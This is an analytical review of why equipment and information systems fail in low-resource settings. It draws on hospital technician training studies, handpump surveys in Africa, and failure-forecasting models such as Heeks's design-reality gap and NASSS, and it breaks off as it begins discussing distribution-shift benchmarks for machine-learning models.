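If equipment fails because supporting conditions are missing, supplying them should reduce failures. Most of the evidence on this is about training. The 2010 repair study led a laboratory at Duke University to develop a course for hospital technicians and introduce it in Rwanda. *Evaluation of the impact of a new biomedical equipment technician curriculum* (Malkin and Perry, 2012) found that 9.6% of equipment in critical departments was out of service at hospitals with a trained technician, compared with 14.8% at matched hospitals without one.

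*Biomedical equipment technician capacity building using a unique evidence-based curriculum improves healthcare* (Malkin and Whittle, 2014) compared 11 technicians who had completed a year of training with nine who had received none. The trained technicians' hospitals had 10.2% of their equipment out of service, compared with 17.8% at the untrained technicians' hospitals (p < 0.01). Both groups of hospitals had technicians, so the difference can't come simply from having someone to do repairs.

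But the hospitals were not randomly assigned to training. A hospital that releases a technician for a year's course may also be better run or have more money, and matching removes only the differences that researchers know about. The people who developed the course also evaluated it. A comparison of 12 hospitals in Honduras gives the finding some support. In *Capacity building for medical equipment technicians improves healthcare*, Whittle and Malkin (2014) report that hospitals with technicians in a training programme had 30% less equipment out of service (p = 0.035). Even so, a lack of parts and accessories remained the greatest obstacle to repair at all the hospitals surveyed.

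*Effect of deploying biomedical equipment technician on the functionality of medical equipment* (Thapa, Yih and colleagues, 2022) examined 2,189 pieces of equipment in Nepal, at 11 hospitals with a technician and 11 without. According to its table of hospital characteristics, spare parts were unavailable at four of the hospitals with a technician and ten of those without. Any difference in how much equipment worked could therefore come from the parts, the technician or both. The technician may also be the person who gets the parts ordered.

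In the first round of NEST360 data, hospitals with better-prepared workshops had somewhat more working devices in their newborn units (a correlation of 0.32, where 1 would be a perfect match). By 2023 the correlation had disappeared (−0.10, statistically indistinguishable from zero). One possible reason is that the programme had improved equipment and maintenance everywhere, so workshop quality no longer made much difference. Another is that a machine needs several things at once, so better tools don't help if it is waiting for a valve. The workshop score also gives all 186 of its items equal weight, so it may not reflect what matters most for repairs.

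The longest record of a well-supported system comes from the Gambian hospital that ran its concentrators on battery-backed power, where 12 of 14 were still in service at the end. Bradley and colleagues report that technicians inspected each machine about 3.5 times a year and found something to correct in 5% of inspections. Maintenance kept the machines out of use for 3.9% of their days in service, but the hospital always had a spare. Maintenance and repairs for all 14 cost an estimated $1,361, or about one cent per hour of operation, and the battery unit cost roughly $8,000. Even so, the researchers estimate that the hospital paid at most half of what the same oxygen would have cost in cylinders, and saved more than $45,000.

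The Gambian machines had run for a median of 10,702 hours, almost the same as the 10,823 recorded in Nigeria, so running time alone doesn't explain why so few of the Nigerian machines were fit for use. Brand doesn't fully explain it either. AirSep made all 14 Gambian concentrators and six of the Nigerian ones. Of those six, five produced oxygen below 85% purity and the sixth was electrically incompatible. The comparison isn't exact, because the Gambian study reports whether machines were in service but not their measured purity.

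A hospital with fewer staff or longer power cuts could not simply copy this system. The evaluation covered one site, had no comparison hospital and did not measure whether patients did better. Graham, King and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Reducing global inequities in medical oxygen access* that running costs make up 50% to 80% of the total cost of an oxygen system, and note that these costs have attracted little investment. The Gambian hospital paid for stable power, parts, training and maintenance together, so we can't tell from its success which of these a poorer hospital could safely leave out.

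## What do failures of water pumps and other infrastructure add?

Hospitals own hundreds of kinds of machine, which makes it hard to work out which missing condition stopped any one of them. Handpumps are easier to compare because a few public designs are used across many countries, and all work in much the same way. A user moves a lever, which lifts rods inside a long pipe, and a plunger at the bottom draws water up from a borehole. MacAllister, Nedaw and colleagues (2022), in *Contribution of physical factors to handpump borehole functionality in Africa*, estimate that sub-Saharan Africa has 500,000 to 1.5 million handpumps, serving up to 200 million people. The pumps use no electricity, so power problems, a common cause of equipment failure in hospitals, can't explain why they fail.

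About one in four of these pumps is not working at any given time, according to a 2019 review by Tim Foster and colleagues, who estimated that roughly 175,000 were idle in 2015. The figure is approximate, and MacAllister and colleagues cite it as "as many as one in four" in their text but as more than 25% in their summary.

A bigger difficulty is deciding what counts as working. Bonsor, MacDonald and colleagues (2018), in *The need for a standard approach*, discuss a review of 111 studies. Of these, 34% counted a pump as working if it was in use when somebody visited. Another 28% gave no definition and mostly seem to have assumed the same thing.

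### Tiered functionality

Bonsor and colleagues propose **tiered functionality**, which means judging a system by successively stricter tests. The first test for a handpump is whether it gives any water on the day it is tested. The second is whether it gives at least 10 litres a minute, the usual design yield. The third also requires that it was out of action for less than 30 days in the past year, and the fourth adds that the water must meet WHO standards for chemistry and bacteria.

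In 2016 the Hidden Crisis research project, led by the British Geological Survey, applied these tests to about 200 boreholes with handpumps in each of three countries. The results are in Kebede, MacDonald and colleagues (2017), *OR/17/024 Survey 1 Results, Ethiopia*; Mwathunga, MacDonald and colleagues (2017), *Survey 1 Country Report*, on Malawi; and Owor, MacDonald and colleagues (2017), *OR/17/029 Survey 1 Results, Uganda*.

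| Share of all pumps that passed | Ethiopia | Malawi | Uganda |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives water on the day | 82% | 74% | 55% |
| Also gives 10 litres a minute | 59% | 67% | 34% |
| Also out for less than 30 days in the past year | 45% | 58% | 23% |
| Also meets water-quality standards | 28% | 41% | 18% |

These figures are shares of all pumps, not of the pumps that passed the previous test, though the project's own summaries sometimes confuse the two. The abstract of the Ethiopian report, *UPGro Hidden Crisis Research Consortium*, implies that 28% of the reliable pumps had good water, which would be only 13% of all pumps. But in the detailed results, 27.5% of all pumps passed every test and another 17.5% failed only on water quality, which together make up the 45% that were reliable. The Malawian summary states that 42% of the working pumps lack sufficient yield or reliability. In fact, 42%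 of all pumps failed the third test, including the 26% that gave no water. Among working pumps, the share is about 22%.

The choice of test changes which country looks better. Ethiopia is ahead of Malawi on the first test and behind on the other three. Some of that could be chance, because the 200 pumps in each country came from a limited number of districts, and the Ethiopian survey covered only the volcanic highlands. Still, a donor who saw only the first row would probably choose the wrong country as a model.

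Uganda's 55% is far below the official national figure of 86%. Owor and colleagues attribute the gap to their sampling. They chose at random from all the handpump boreholes villagers could list, including abandoned ones, which made up 30.6% of the sample. Excluding those raises the working share to about 80%, much closer to the official figure. If official records drop pumps that villages have abandoned, they have the same flaw as hospital inventories that leave out broken machines.

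The fourth test also detects silent failures. Nearly four in ten of Ethiopia's reliable, high-yielding pumps gave water that failed the standard, mostly because of invisible bacteria. The standard is strict, since a single detected coliform fails the pump, so not all of this water was necessarily dangerous. The country reports also treat water quality as part of service, separate from whether the pump functions. That seems reasonable for judging the pump, but a family drinking the water would care about both its quality and whether the pump works.

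### What 145 dismantled pumps looked like inside

In 2017 and 2018 the project's teams returned to 145 of the sites. They pulled each pump out of the ground, ran a pumping test and lowered a camera into the borehole. They had picked about ten sites per country in each of six grades, from fully working to abandoned, so the percentages describe this sample, not African handpumps in general.

A pumping test measures transmissivity, which is how readily water moves through the rock towards the borehole. A handpump needs a transmissivity of about 1.4 square metres per day to deliver its design yield. Transmissivity was below that level at 19% of the sites. The share was 8% in Ethiopia, 16% in Malawi and about 30% in Uganda.

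Like the 50 Hz supply in Banjul, this is a context mismatch that repairs can't fix, but one measurement before installation could have revealed it.

Other faults were easier to fix. At 38% of sites, the cylinder, the part that draws the water in, sat less than 10 metres below the water table. A cylinder this shallow can run dry when many people pump, but a mechanic can lower it by adding pipe and rod if the borehole is deep enough.

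The pipes and rods were in poor condition nearly everywhere, and 53% of the galvanised iron pipes had corroded. In Uganda, 69% of galvanised rods had corroded, compared with 3.5% of stainless steel ones. Switching materials could therefore help, but how long a material lasts can also depend on local conditions. About 81% of plastic pipes in Malawi were damaged, compared with only 1% in Uganda. Malawian mechanics routinely cut the glued plastic pipes apart to reach the components below. The pumps in the two countries also differ in design, so the repair method may not explain the whole difference.

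The condition of the pipes and rods did not help to predict which pumps performed badly. MacAllister and colleagues think this is because almost all the pipes and rods were in bad condition. A regression can only detect the effect of a factor that varies. If every pump in a district has thin pipes, the pipes may shorten the life of every pump and still show no correlation with failure.

Prediction was hard even with all these measurements. The team's model classified pumps as fully functional, unreliable, low-yielding, or both unreliable and low-yielding. When they trained it on 80% of the data and tested it on the rest, it was right about 53% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing among the four grades.

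### Breaking down and staying broken

MacAllister, Whaley and colleagues (2026), in *Connecting narratives and numbers*, went back to the same 145 sites and combined the physical measurements with scores for seven social factors: demand on the pump, money, leadership, motivation, skills, spare parts and outside support. They then looked separately at whether a pump had broken down in the past year and how long it had been out of action.

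Whether a pump had failed at all depended mostly on its condition, the layout of the borehole and the groundwater, while whether its total downtime exceeded four weeks depended mostly on demand, money and access to spare parts. This makes sense because corrosion can determine when a pipe breaks, but the pump then stays broken until somebody finds and pays for a new pipe.

The regressions are weaker evidence for this split than they may seem. The failure model used 100 pumps and the downtime model only 70, with 11 candidate factors. The two sets of pumps were not the same, and the paper warns against comparing its measures directly. Villagers supplied the breakdown histories from memory. The researchers who scored each village's motivation and leadership worked alongside the people examining the pump, so a bad pump may have influenced the scores. The split also isn't clean, because demand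 affected failure as well as downtime, and the length of the latest breakdown depended partly on transmissivity and the cylinder's position.

A better reason to keep breakdown frequency and repair time apart is that different combinations of the two can leave a pump broken for the same share of the time. If a pump runs for an average of M days between breakdowns and each repair takes R days, that share is R/(M + R). A pump that runs for 90 days and then waits 30 for repair is broken 25% of the time, and so is one that runs for three years and then waits a year. A survey on a random day is equally likely to find either one broken. Stronger pipes could double the first pump's time between breakdowns, while a nearby parts shop could halve its repair time. Either change would cut the share to about 14%.

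Some choices push M and R in opposite directions. The India Mark II is a heavy-duty pump that villagers can't easily repair themselves, while the Afridev was designed for village repair. At one Ethiopian site that had switched from the India Mark II to the Afridev, people remembered the old pump needing fewer repairs. Suppose a sturdier pump runs for 180 days instead of 90 but takes 60 days to repair instead of 30. Both pumps are broken 25% of the time, so a regression on survey data would show no effect of pump type.

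A factor that predicts whether a pump works on a given day may not predict how often it fails or how quickly it is repaired. Anyone forecasting failures needs to know both the failure rate and the repair time, and the same would hold for an AI system that a clinic depends on. UPGro's *Key recommendations*, from the groundwater research programme that included Hidden Crisis, advise planners to accept that pumps will break down and to reduce both the number of breakdowns and the repair time.

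Repair can become harder when outside support disappears, even if the pump and the ground stay the same. At one site in Ethiopia, a foreign charity had maintained an India Mark II pump with equipment for lifting its heavy iron pipes. The charity left abruptly, and the district water office took over without that equipment. Its staff had to pull the pipes out by hand and were reluctant to attempt some repairs. In the following year, the pump broke down more than three times and was out of service for over a month in total.

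At a Ugandan site, about 400 households relied on a borehole handpump, though manufacturers design these pumps for up to 300 people. The borehole was also in ground that transmitted too little water for a handpump. The caretaker collected fees six or twelve months in advance, so when the pump broke she usually already had the money and had less reason to hurry. She could also use a breakdown to ask for more. The ground conditions and overuse help to explain why the pump failed, and the payment system helps to explain why repairs were slow.

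Cases like this may explain why the study found that villages with a poorly working finance system were more likely to have repeated breakdowns than villages with no formal system at all. The same was true, more weakly, of outside support. The sample was small, but the finding is a reason not to treat a supporting condition as simply present or absent. In the 2016 Malawian survey, 86% of the local management arrangements scored as functional or highly functional, but only 58% of the pumps passed the first three tests.

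### Four levels of cause

Bonsor and colleagues sort the causes of pump failure into four levels:

- **Primary causes** are the immediate faults, such as a broken part, low yield or bad water.
- **Secondary causes** produce those faults. They include the geology, a badly chosen site, missing spare parts and neglected maintenance.
- **Underlying conditions** are the institutions, finances and social arrangements that make such problems more or less likely.
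- **Long-term trends** include rising demand for water, changes in how villages govern their pumps, falling groundwater and climate change.

In an earlier pilot in 2013, some of the same researchers examined ten failed pumps in northeast Uganda, as Bonsor, Oates and colleagues (2015) report in *A Hidden Crisis*. The primary cause of failure at one pump, labelled A17, was that it gave too little water.

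To find the secondary cause, the team ran a pumping test, which showed that the rock had low transmissivity. Their camera then showed water seeping through the joints of the borehole's lining from a shallow layer of weathered rock that the builders had sealed off. A lining with openings at that depth, or a better site, might have provided enough water. The villagers also had trouble getting repairs and spare parts, but the team did not think this had caused the failure. Repairs could not have done much for a borehole that yielded so little water.

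The underlying conditions are less certain. Nobody could establish how the builders had chosen the site for A17, but across the districts, trained engineers or hydrogeologists rarely supervised the drilling. The report blames staff shortages and contracts that reward drillers for cutting corners. Under a "no water, no pay" contract, for example, a driller has a reason to pass off a marginal borehole as a success.

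*OR/15/019 Pilot study results* reports that most field sites had no record of the original depth, yield or water level. Without these records, nobody could have shown whether there was a long-term trend, such as a fall in the water table under A17.

The first level suggests replacing parts, the second drilling a new borehole, and the third changing contracts and improving supervision, which would also protect future pumps. But the evidence gets weaker at each level, from a visible fault to a guess about institutions. The deepest cause is not necessarily the most important one.

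Another pump in the pilot, A18, failed for different reasons. It served a school, heavy use wore out the part above ground, and the village committee could not raise money for repairs. So even ten pumps in two neighbouring districts did not share one explanation. Most of them had problems with siting or construction. This surprised the researchers, because people in the area usually blamed village management.

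The pilot looked only at pumps that had failed, which is a serious limitation. Corrosion had contributed to almost all the failures, and a programme in eastern Uganda had advised against galvanised iron since the 1990s. Among the 145 dismantled pumps, though, the pipes and rods were in poor condition in every grade, including the fully working one. Corrosion probably harms pumps, but the pilot can't show how much without working pumps for comparison.

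### Predictors from larger surveys

Taking pumps apart is slow, so most statistical work relies on government or charity records. The best-known example is Tim Foster's *Predictors of Sustainability for Community-Managed Handpumps in Sub-Saharan Africa* (2013), which used data on about 25,000 pumps in Liberia, Sierra Leone and Uganda. In all three countries, a pump was more likely not to be working if it was older, farther from the district or county capital, or in a village that collected no fees. Other factors, such as the availability of a mechanic, regular servicing and the distance to spare parts, were significant in only one or two of the countries.

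Fisher and colleagues (2015) found partly similar results in a later study of 1,509 water sources in the Afram Plains of Ghana. Age and fee collection again mattered, as did the form of management, the number of other sources nearby and the district.

These data are cross-sectional, with each pump recorded only once, so they can't separate the causes of failure from its effects. Fee collection is the clearest example. Collecting fees may help villages keep their pumps running, but villages also stop paying when a pump breaks. In the Ugandan pilot, committees did not collect fees during long outages, and people were reluctant to pay for bad water even when repairs were possible. Some of the correlation between fees and working pumps therefore exists because failure reduces fee collection.

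Distance from the capital doesn't have this problem, because a pump's failure can't change how far away it is. But distance may be a proxy for several things at once, including slow deliveries, few mechanics and poverty, so it helps predict which pumps will fail but is a poor guide to what to fix.

A forecast made before installation can use only what is known by then. That includes distance and groundwater, but not whether villagers will still be paying in five years.

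Foster and colleagues (2018) avoided part of this problem by studying more than 300 handpumps on Kenya's south coast. They had records of conditions when the pumps were installed, from the 1980s onwards, and could track how long each pump lasted. Pumps failed sooner where the water was saltier or deeper and where the borehole drew from loose sand. The risk also appeared to rise with distance from a parts supplier. The water and ground conditions were recorded before the failures, so the failures can't have caused them. This design is the right one for testing a forecast, though the study covers only one stretch of coast and salty water may matter less elsewhere.

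### Unfinished buildings and World Bank projects

These pumps were all built, but some public projects are never finished. In *The Political Economy of Unfinished Development Projects* (2017), Martin Williams assembled a database of more than 14,000 small public projects in Ghana, such as schools and latrines. He estimates that local governments never finish about a third of the projects they start, and that these unfinished projects use up nearly a fifth of local investment.

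Williams argues that projects go unfinished because local politicians have too little money for all the projects they want and can't hold each other to an agreement about which to finish. Money then moves to new projects before the old ones are complete. He finds that the pattern fits neither corruption nor politicians rewarding their supporters. He also finds that the rules attached to funding can raise completion rates.

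A half-built school fits the idea of context mismatch only loosely, because it is never used. But its plan did assume that funding would continue, which is a condition outside the building. A survey of schools in use would miss half-built ones.

The Ghanaian projects also shared one national government, so the country alone can't explain why some were finished and others weren't. Denizer, Kaufmann and Kraay (2013) found a similar pattern in *Good Countries or Good Projects?*, a study of over 6,000 World Bank projects evaluated between 1983 and 2011. About 80% of the variation in project ratings was between projects in the same country. The ratings correlated with project size, the amount of supervision, the quality of the Bank's project manager and warning flags raised during the work.

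The same study found that projects did considerably better in countries with better policies and institutions. The country can matter even when differences between countries account for little of the variation in outcomes, as the pump surveys show. Uganda's failure rate on the simplest test was 45%, two and a half times Ethiopia's 18%. Yet if each pump scores 1 for working and 0 for not working, and the three countries count equally, differences between countries account for only about 6% of the variation. Most of the rest arises because every country has both working and broken pumps. Some of the variation in the World Bank ratings may also be noise, since two evaluators might judge the same project differently.

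A national failure rate is useful to someone who plans to install a thousand pumps, but much less useful for judging any one of them. Even districts within a country can differ a lot. In Malawi, 65% of pumps were working in both Machinga and Nkhotakota, but 50% passed the reliability test in Machinga and only 30% in Nkhotakota. With about 40 pumps in each district, part of that gap may be chance. The national rate can't help someone choose between two villages in the same country, but a two-hour pumping test might.

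## Can failure be predicted by scoring the gap between a design and local conditions?

A pumping test checks one condition at one site, but someone planning a larger system has to check many, from the power supply to the habits of the staff, and combine them into one forecast. Richard Heeks of the University of Manchester proposed a method for information systems (computer systems together with the people and procedures around them) in developing countries. He uses the term **design-reality gap** for the difference between the conditions a system is designed for and the conditions where it is used. He argues that the larger the gap, the greater the risk of failure.

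*Why Health Care Information Systems Succeed or Fail* (Heeks, Mundy and Salazar, 1999) divides the gap into seven dimensions. It illustrates them with a home computer network for 26 AIDS patients and a British hospital's expert system, which is software that imitates a specialist's decisions.

| Dimension | Patient network | Expert system |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Patients could look up or ask for what they needed | Produced statistics that few people wanted |
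| Technology | Basic computers and existing network links | Needed more powerful equipment than the hospital had |
| Processes | Supported the ways patients already sought information | Automated decisions that staff made themselves |
| Objectives and values | Offered contact that patients said they valued | Medical staff feared automation, and managers had other priorities |
| Staffing and skills | Needed one nurse now and then | Was hard to use |
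| Management and structures | Fitted existing health services | Little gap |
| Other resources (money and time) | Equipment cost $350 per patient | Was slow and costly to run |

The patients used their network about 300 times each in six months, while the hospital abandoned its pilot. But Heeks and colleagues knew both outcomes before they assessed the gaps. Nearly all the gaps within each case also suggest the same outcome, so these examples can't show how to forecast a project with one large gap and six small ones.

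### From seven ratings to a forecast

The 1999 paper concedes that there is no straightforward way to measure a gap. Heeks (2003), in *Most eGovernment-for-Development Projects Fail*, offers a step-by-step guide for e-government, the use of information technology in public administration. People involved in the project rate each dimension from 0 to 10. A 0 means that the design requires no change from current reality, 5 means some change, and 10 means complete and radical change. They add up the ratings and look up the total:

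| Total | Forecast if nobody closes the gaps |
|---|---|
| 0–14 | May well succeed |
| 15–28 | Might partly fail |
| 29–42 | Might fail totally, or may well partly fail |
| 43–56 | May well fail |
| 57–70 | Will almost certainly fail |

These bands divide the scale into five equal parts, which suggests that Heeks chose them for convenience rather than fitting them to the outcomes of past projects.

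Richard Heeks estimates that 35% of e-government projects in developing countries are total failures, 50% are partial failures and 15% are successes. *Evaluation of Outcomes/Impacts on Good Governance* (2014) reproduces his definitions. In a total failure, people never put the system into use or abandon it immediately. A partial failure misses major goals or has significant undesirable outcomes. In a success, most of the groups involved attain their major goals without significant undesirable outcomes.

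These estimates are over 20 years old and poorly documented. Masiero's *The Origins of Failure* (2016) attributes them to survey data but gives no sample size. An article in The Conversation gives similar figures for digital government projects worldwide, with 30% total failures, 50–60% partial failures and under 20% successes. However, it describes the partial failures as projects that went over budget or missed deadlines. A late project can still achieve all its goals, so these figures don't confirm Heeks's. Tiago Peixoto, a governance specialist at the World Bank, also puts successes at under 20%, citing the bank's *Digital Dividends* report.

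If Heeks's estimates are right, someone who predicted total or partial failure for every project would be correct 85% of the time. A scoring method is useful only if it can pick out the 15% that succeed, or tell the total failures from the partial ones.

### Three typical gaps

Heeks identifies three situations that tend to produce large gaps. In a **hard-soft gap**, designers assume that people follow formal rules more closely than they do. Heeks and colleagues describe a North American intensive care unit where the law required nurses to document a full assessment of each patient within the first 90 minutes of a shift. Nurses sometimes had to treat a critically ill patient first and write up the assessment later. Paper records let them work around the rule, but a new computer system logged the time of every entry, so some nurses did not use it.

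A **private-public gap** arises when a public organization adopts a system designed for private firms, and a **country context gap** arises when a system moves from one country to another. British public hospitals faced both when they bought nursing systems designed for private hospitals in the United States, and fewer than 30% got their systems fully working. A health information project in the Philippines was planned on the assumption that skilled programmers, experienced project managers and sound infrastructure would be available, but none were.

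Heeks and colleagues warn that these categories are stereotypes, since conditions also vary greatly within a country. Country gaps also don't arise only between rich and poor countries. *Causes of E-Government Success and Failure*, summarizing Heeks (2003), gives the example that a system designed for New Delhi probably won't suit Johannesburg.

### Scoring the Banjul concentrators

Heeks designed the model for information systems, but its dimensions also apply fairly well to hospital equipment. The ratings below are rough guesses made with knowledge of what went wrong in Banjul.

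| Dimension | Rating | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Information | 1 | An alarm sounded when a machine failed |
| Technology | 10 | The machines needed a different voltage and frequency |
| Processes | 1 | Nurses already gave patients oxygen |
| Objectives and values | 1 | The hospital had asked for concentrators |
| Staffing and skills | 4 | The technicians did not know the machines |
| Management and structures | 2 | The wards needed little reorganization |
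| Other resources | 2 | The machines were free, but upkeep was not |
| **Total** | **21** | **Might partly fail** |

In fact, every machine ended up in storage. Doubling the six smaller ratings would raise the total only to 32, still in the middle band. A project with a fatal technical gap and no other gap would score 10, which would place it among projects that "may well succeed".

The score would have looked even better at the time. The hospital knew about the voltage and bought transformers, so a reasonable person might have rated technology at 2, for a total of 13, again in the best band. Even someone who knew about the frequency might not have considered the difference between 60 and 50 hertz radical. Heeks's scale measures how much has to change, but a small difference can stop a machine completely.

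### Adding the gaps or taking the largest

An alternative is to score a project by its largest gap alone, since one serious mismatch can be enough to make it fail. The concentrators score 10 out of 10 under this method. But it ignores the other gaps, and a single mistaken rating can make a good project look likely to fail.

A simple probability model shows what each method misses. Suppose each gap has its own chance *p* of sinking the project, independent of the others. The project survives only if it gets past all seven:

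P(survival) = (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − p₇)

In a hypothetical example, a project with a gap rated 4 has a 10% chance of failing, and a project with a gap rated 10 is certain to fail.

| Project | Sum | Largest gap | Chance of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banjul concentrators | 21 | 10 | 100% |
| All seven gaps rated 4 | 28 | 4 | 52% |
| One gap rated 4, the rest 0 | 4 | 4 | 10% |

Adding the ratings makes the second project look riskier than the concentrators. Using only the largest rating makes the second and third projects look equally risky, though one is about five times as likely to fail as the other.

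Gap scores can be added if each is −ln(1 − p), where p is the chance that the gap causes failure, because taking logarithms turns the product of the chances of avoiding failure into a sum. This score is about 0.1 for a 10% risk, 2.3 for a 90% risk, and infinite for a certain failure. Heeks's scale stops at 10, so two gaps rated 6 score higher together than one gap that makes failure certain.

Real gaps aren't independent, however. A technician who understood frequency could have stopped the hospital from connecting the concentrators, so better skills would have made the technical gap less damaging. Nobody has good estimates of the individual probabilities either. The practical lesson is to check first for any condition whose absence would certainly stop the system, and to use a total score only for projects that pass that check.

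People who apply the model sometimes look at the gaps separately. In *Steering e-Government Projects from Failure to Success*, Lessa, Negash and Belachew asked four groups of people about a land records system in an Ethiopian city. They found the more serious gaps in management, staffing, and objectives and values, and based an action plan on those gaps.

### Has anyone tested the forecasts?

No published study seems to have scored a set of projects before launch and then compared the scores with the outcomes. The Ethiopian land study comes closest, because Lessa and colleagues examined a project that was still under way, while most studies, they note, look at failures after the event. But the project had already partly failed and partly succeeded when they chose it, and they produced an action plan rather than a forecast that later events could prove wrong.

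Heeks's work on e-government includes six case studies and an account of using the method to reduce risk in a real project, an epidemiology service. The paper's study questions describe that project as a relative success. One project isn't enough to establish that the method caused the success, since the project might have succeeded without it.

Nyansiro, Mtebe and Kissaka (2021) applied the model to published accounts of failed e-government projects and identified 18 causal factors with 181 root causes. Poor specification of what the system had to do was among the most common factors. Like the Ugandan pilot of ten failed pumps, the study had no successes for comparison.

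A successful Ethiopian project may count against the model. *Lessons Learned from an e-Government Implementation* (Lessa et al., 2012) reports higher gaps for it on five of the seven dimensions. If "higher" means large, adding the gaps would have given too pessimistic a forecast. But the word may only mean larger than the gaps in processes and management, in which case the project is weak evidence about the model.

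A fair test would hide the scores from the project team until the outcome was known. A team that sees a high score may close the gaps, and the project's success would then make the forecast look wrong. Withholding a serious warning from a hospital would be hard to justify, so the test would suit low-risk systems better.

### Whose design and whose reality?

The study questions published with Heeks's *Failure, Success and Improvisation of Information Systems Projects in Developing Countries* include whose design and whose reality the gap covers. Managers and staff may describe the same hospital differently. In *Mind the gap*, Barata, Cunha and Melo Santos (2018) measure this difference by comparing how managers and service staff judge whether hospital information systems meet quality standards.

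People disagree about outcomes too. Stanforth, in *Analysing e-Government Project Failure*, notes that success and failure depend on who is judging and when, and that political or contractual disputes often affect the judgment. Forecasters therefore have to specify in advance what would count as failure, and for whom.

Even a group that agrees can be wrong about its own work. Nurses at one British hospital said they planned each patient's care in writing, and they made this a requirement for their new computer system. In practice they rarely wrote the plans, because they found them time-consuming and mostly unnecessary. The new system forced them to, so it took longer than the old way of working. A score based on interviews with the nurses would have shown almost no gap between the system's design and their work.

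One remedy is to score each group's answers separately and check them by watching people work before accepting them. Heeks and colleagues recommend observation and early prototypes for this purpose. This takes longer than a questionnaire, but separate scores show large disagreements between groups that an average would hide.

### Kerala's ration cards

Masiero's case is harder to fit to the model. Poor households in the Indian state of Kerala need a ration card to buy subsidized food, and in August 2010 the state had a backlog of about 600,000 applications. It launched an online system the following month. People could apply at government-run internet centres, and a central office in the capital processed the applications. Masiero conducted 126 interviews in 2011 and 2012 and found that the online system had almost entirely replaced paper. Applying was quicker, but people still waited a long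 time for their cards.

The designers had computerized the application stage and done little about the central office, where the applications were getting stuck. If the internet centres accepted 1,000 applications a day and the office could process only 300, the backlog would grow by 700 a day, however well the centres worked. Masiero's evidence on delays comes from interviews, not processing times, so it doesn't show exactly how much the system helped.

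She classifies the problem as a gap in objectives and values, because the state wanted faster cards and the design didn't provide them. This lets the model account for the failure, but nearly any failure fits this dimension afterwards, because a failed system has, almost by definition, not done what somebody wanted. To predict the failure, an assessor would have had to state the goal in advance, such as the number of days from application to card, and follow an application through every office.

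Ignorance doesn't seem to explain the design. The designers worked closely with the department responsible, and the software for the central office was simple and affordable. Masiero argues that politicians preferred a service that voters could see before the 2011 state election. If so, telling the designers about the gap would not have been enough to close it.

### Closing every gap would change nothing

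Heeks and colleagues acknowledge that a system that matched its setting exactly would leave that setting unchanged, so a project intended to bring about change needs some gap. Kerala's design demanded little change from the central office, which kept the gap there small but also left the bottleneck in place.

A design with a higher gap score is sometimes worth choosing. Suppose a modest system has a 90% chance of producing a benefit worth 10, and an ambitious one has a 50% chance of producing a benefit worth 40. Their expected benefits are 9 and 20, so the ambitious system is the better choice if the organization can withstand a failure.

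This objection is weaker against using the model for forecasts, since a project can be both worth trying and likely to fail. But it helps to separate the changes people want from the ones nobody intended. The Banjul hospital wanted a new source of oxygen but gained nothing from equipment built for a different electrical frequency. Closing the frequency gap would not have reduced the benefit.

### Cartwright's support factors

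The philosopher Nancy Cartwright starts from the different problem of how a government can tell whether a policy that worked in a trial elsewhere will work locally. In *Evidence-Based Policy* (2012), she and Jeremy Hardie argue that a policy never produces its effect alone. It also needs supporting conditions, which they call support factors. They compare these to the ingredients of a cake, because leaving out an essential one spoils the result.

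A simple equation expresses the idea:

outcome = a + b × s × x + w

Here *x* is the policy, *s* is the support factor, *w* stands for other causes, and *a* and *b* are constants. Because *s* multiplies *x*, the policy has no effect where *s* is zero. A successful trial can therefore mislead people about the policy's effect elsewhere. If half the households in a trial have the support factor and gain 10 points, while the rest gain nothing, the average gain is 5 points. Where only a tenth of households have it, the average gain will be 1 point.

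Cartwright and Hardie discuss a nutrition programme that worked in the Indian state of Tamil Nadu and then did poorly in Bangladesh. It taught mothers how to feed their children. This may have worked in Tamil Nadu because it reached the people who decided what children ate. In Bangladesh those people were often not the mothers, since men often did the shopping and mothers-in-law often controlled the food. This explanation also came after the results, though a planner could have asked beforehand who made these decisions.

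Planners can sometimes count a support factor in advance. A trial in Tennessee found that small classes improved pupils' results, and in 1996 California began cutting class sizes statewide. But it had far too few qualified teachers and classrooms. Schools hired many teachers without full credentials, and researchers struggled to find clear benefits.

Cartwright's approach works better than adding scores in the Banjul case, because it predicts failure from a single missing factor. But it only works if somebody thinks to list frequency, and there is no general test for whether the list of factors is complete. It also has no track record of forecasts to compare with Heeks's.

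### NASSS

Health researchers often use another framework, NASSS, which stands for nonadoption, abandonment, and challenges to scale-up, spread and sustainability. Trisha Greenhalgh and colleagues introduced it in *Beyond Adoption* (2017), drawing on 28 earlier frameworks and six case studies of technology in health and social care. They followed the cases for up to three years, with more than 400 hours of observation and 165 interviews.

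NASSS covers seven domains: the illness, the technology, its value to developers and patients, the people who must use it, the organization, the wider political and social setting, and how all of these change over time. Assessors rate each domain as simple, complicated (many parts, but predictable) or complex (unpredictable and hard to separate into parts). Greenhalgh and colleagues found that complicated programmes were difficult but possible to implement, while those with complexity in several domains rarely became part of routine care.

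They hoped the NASSS framework would help people predict success as well as explain it. But the same six cases helped to produce the framework, so they aren't an independent test of it. Seye Abimbola and colleagues (2019) applied it to an Australian programme of computerized advice on heart disease, again after the event. None of this work measures how often NASSS forecasts made before launch are right.

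The framework might also have missed the Banjul failure. An assessor could have rated most domains as simple, because low blood oxygen has a well-known treatment, concentrators are an established technology, and the nurses had to change little about their work. Yet every machine stopped because of a wrong frequency, which is also a simple problem.

Researchers have since applied NASSS to AI. Lea Strohm and colleagues (2020) used it to analyse interviews with 24 people about AI in radiology at seven Dutch hospitals. The main obstacles included inconsistent technical performance, uncertain benefit to clinical practice, and wide differences in how much radiologists and referring doctors trusted the software. Local champions and hospital-wide innovation strategies helped. Jeffry Hogg and colleagues (2023) used the framework to organize a review of interview research on AI in clinics. Both studies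 used NASSS to sort the problems people report with medical AI, but neither used it to forecast which systems would fail.

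## What do distribution-shift benchmarks test, and what do they hold fixed?

Machine-learning researchers often test a model on data that differs from its training data and measure how much worse it does. A standard set of such tests is called a **shift benchmark**. Unlike gap ratings and NASSS, it produces an error rate before anyone installs the system. But it usually tests only the model, while a system in a clinic also depends on power, a working camera and staff with time to read the result.

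### Three kinds of shift

Let X be a model's input and Y the correct answer. P(X) is how common each input is, P(Y) how common each answer is, and P(Y|X) how likely each answer is for a given input. Suppose a hospital trains a model to find tuberculosis (TB) on chest X-rays, and a clinic elsewhere starts using it.

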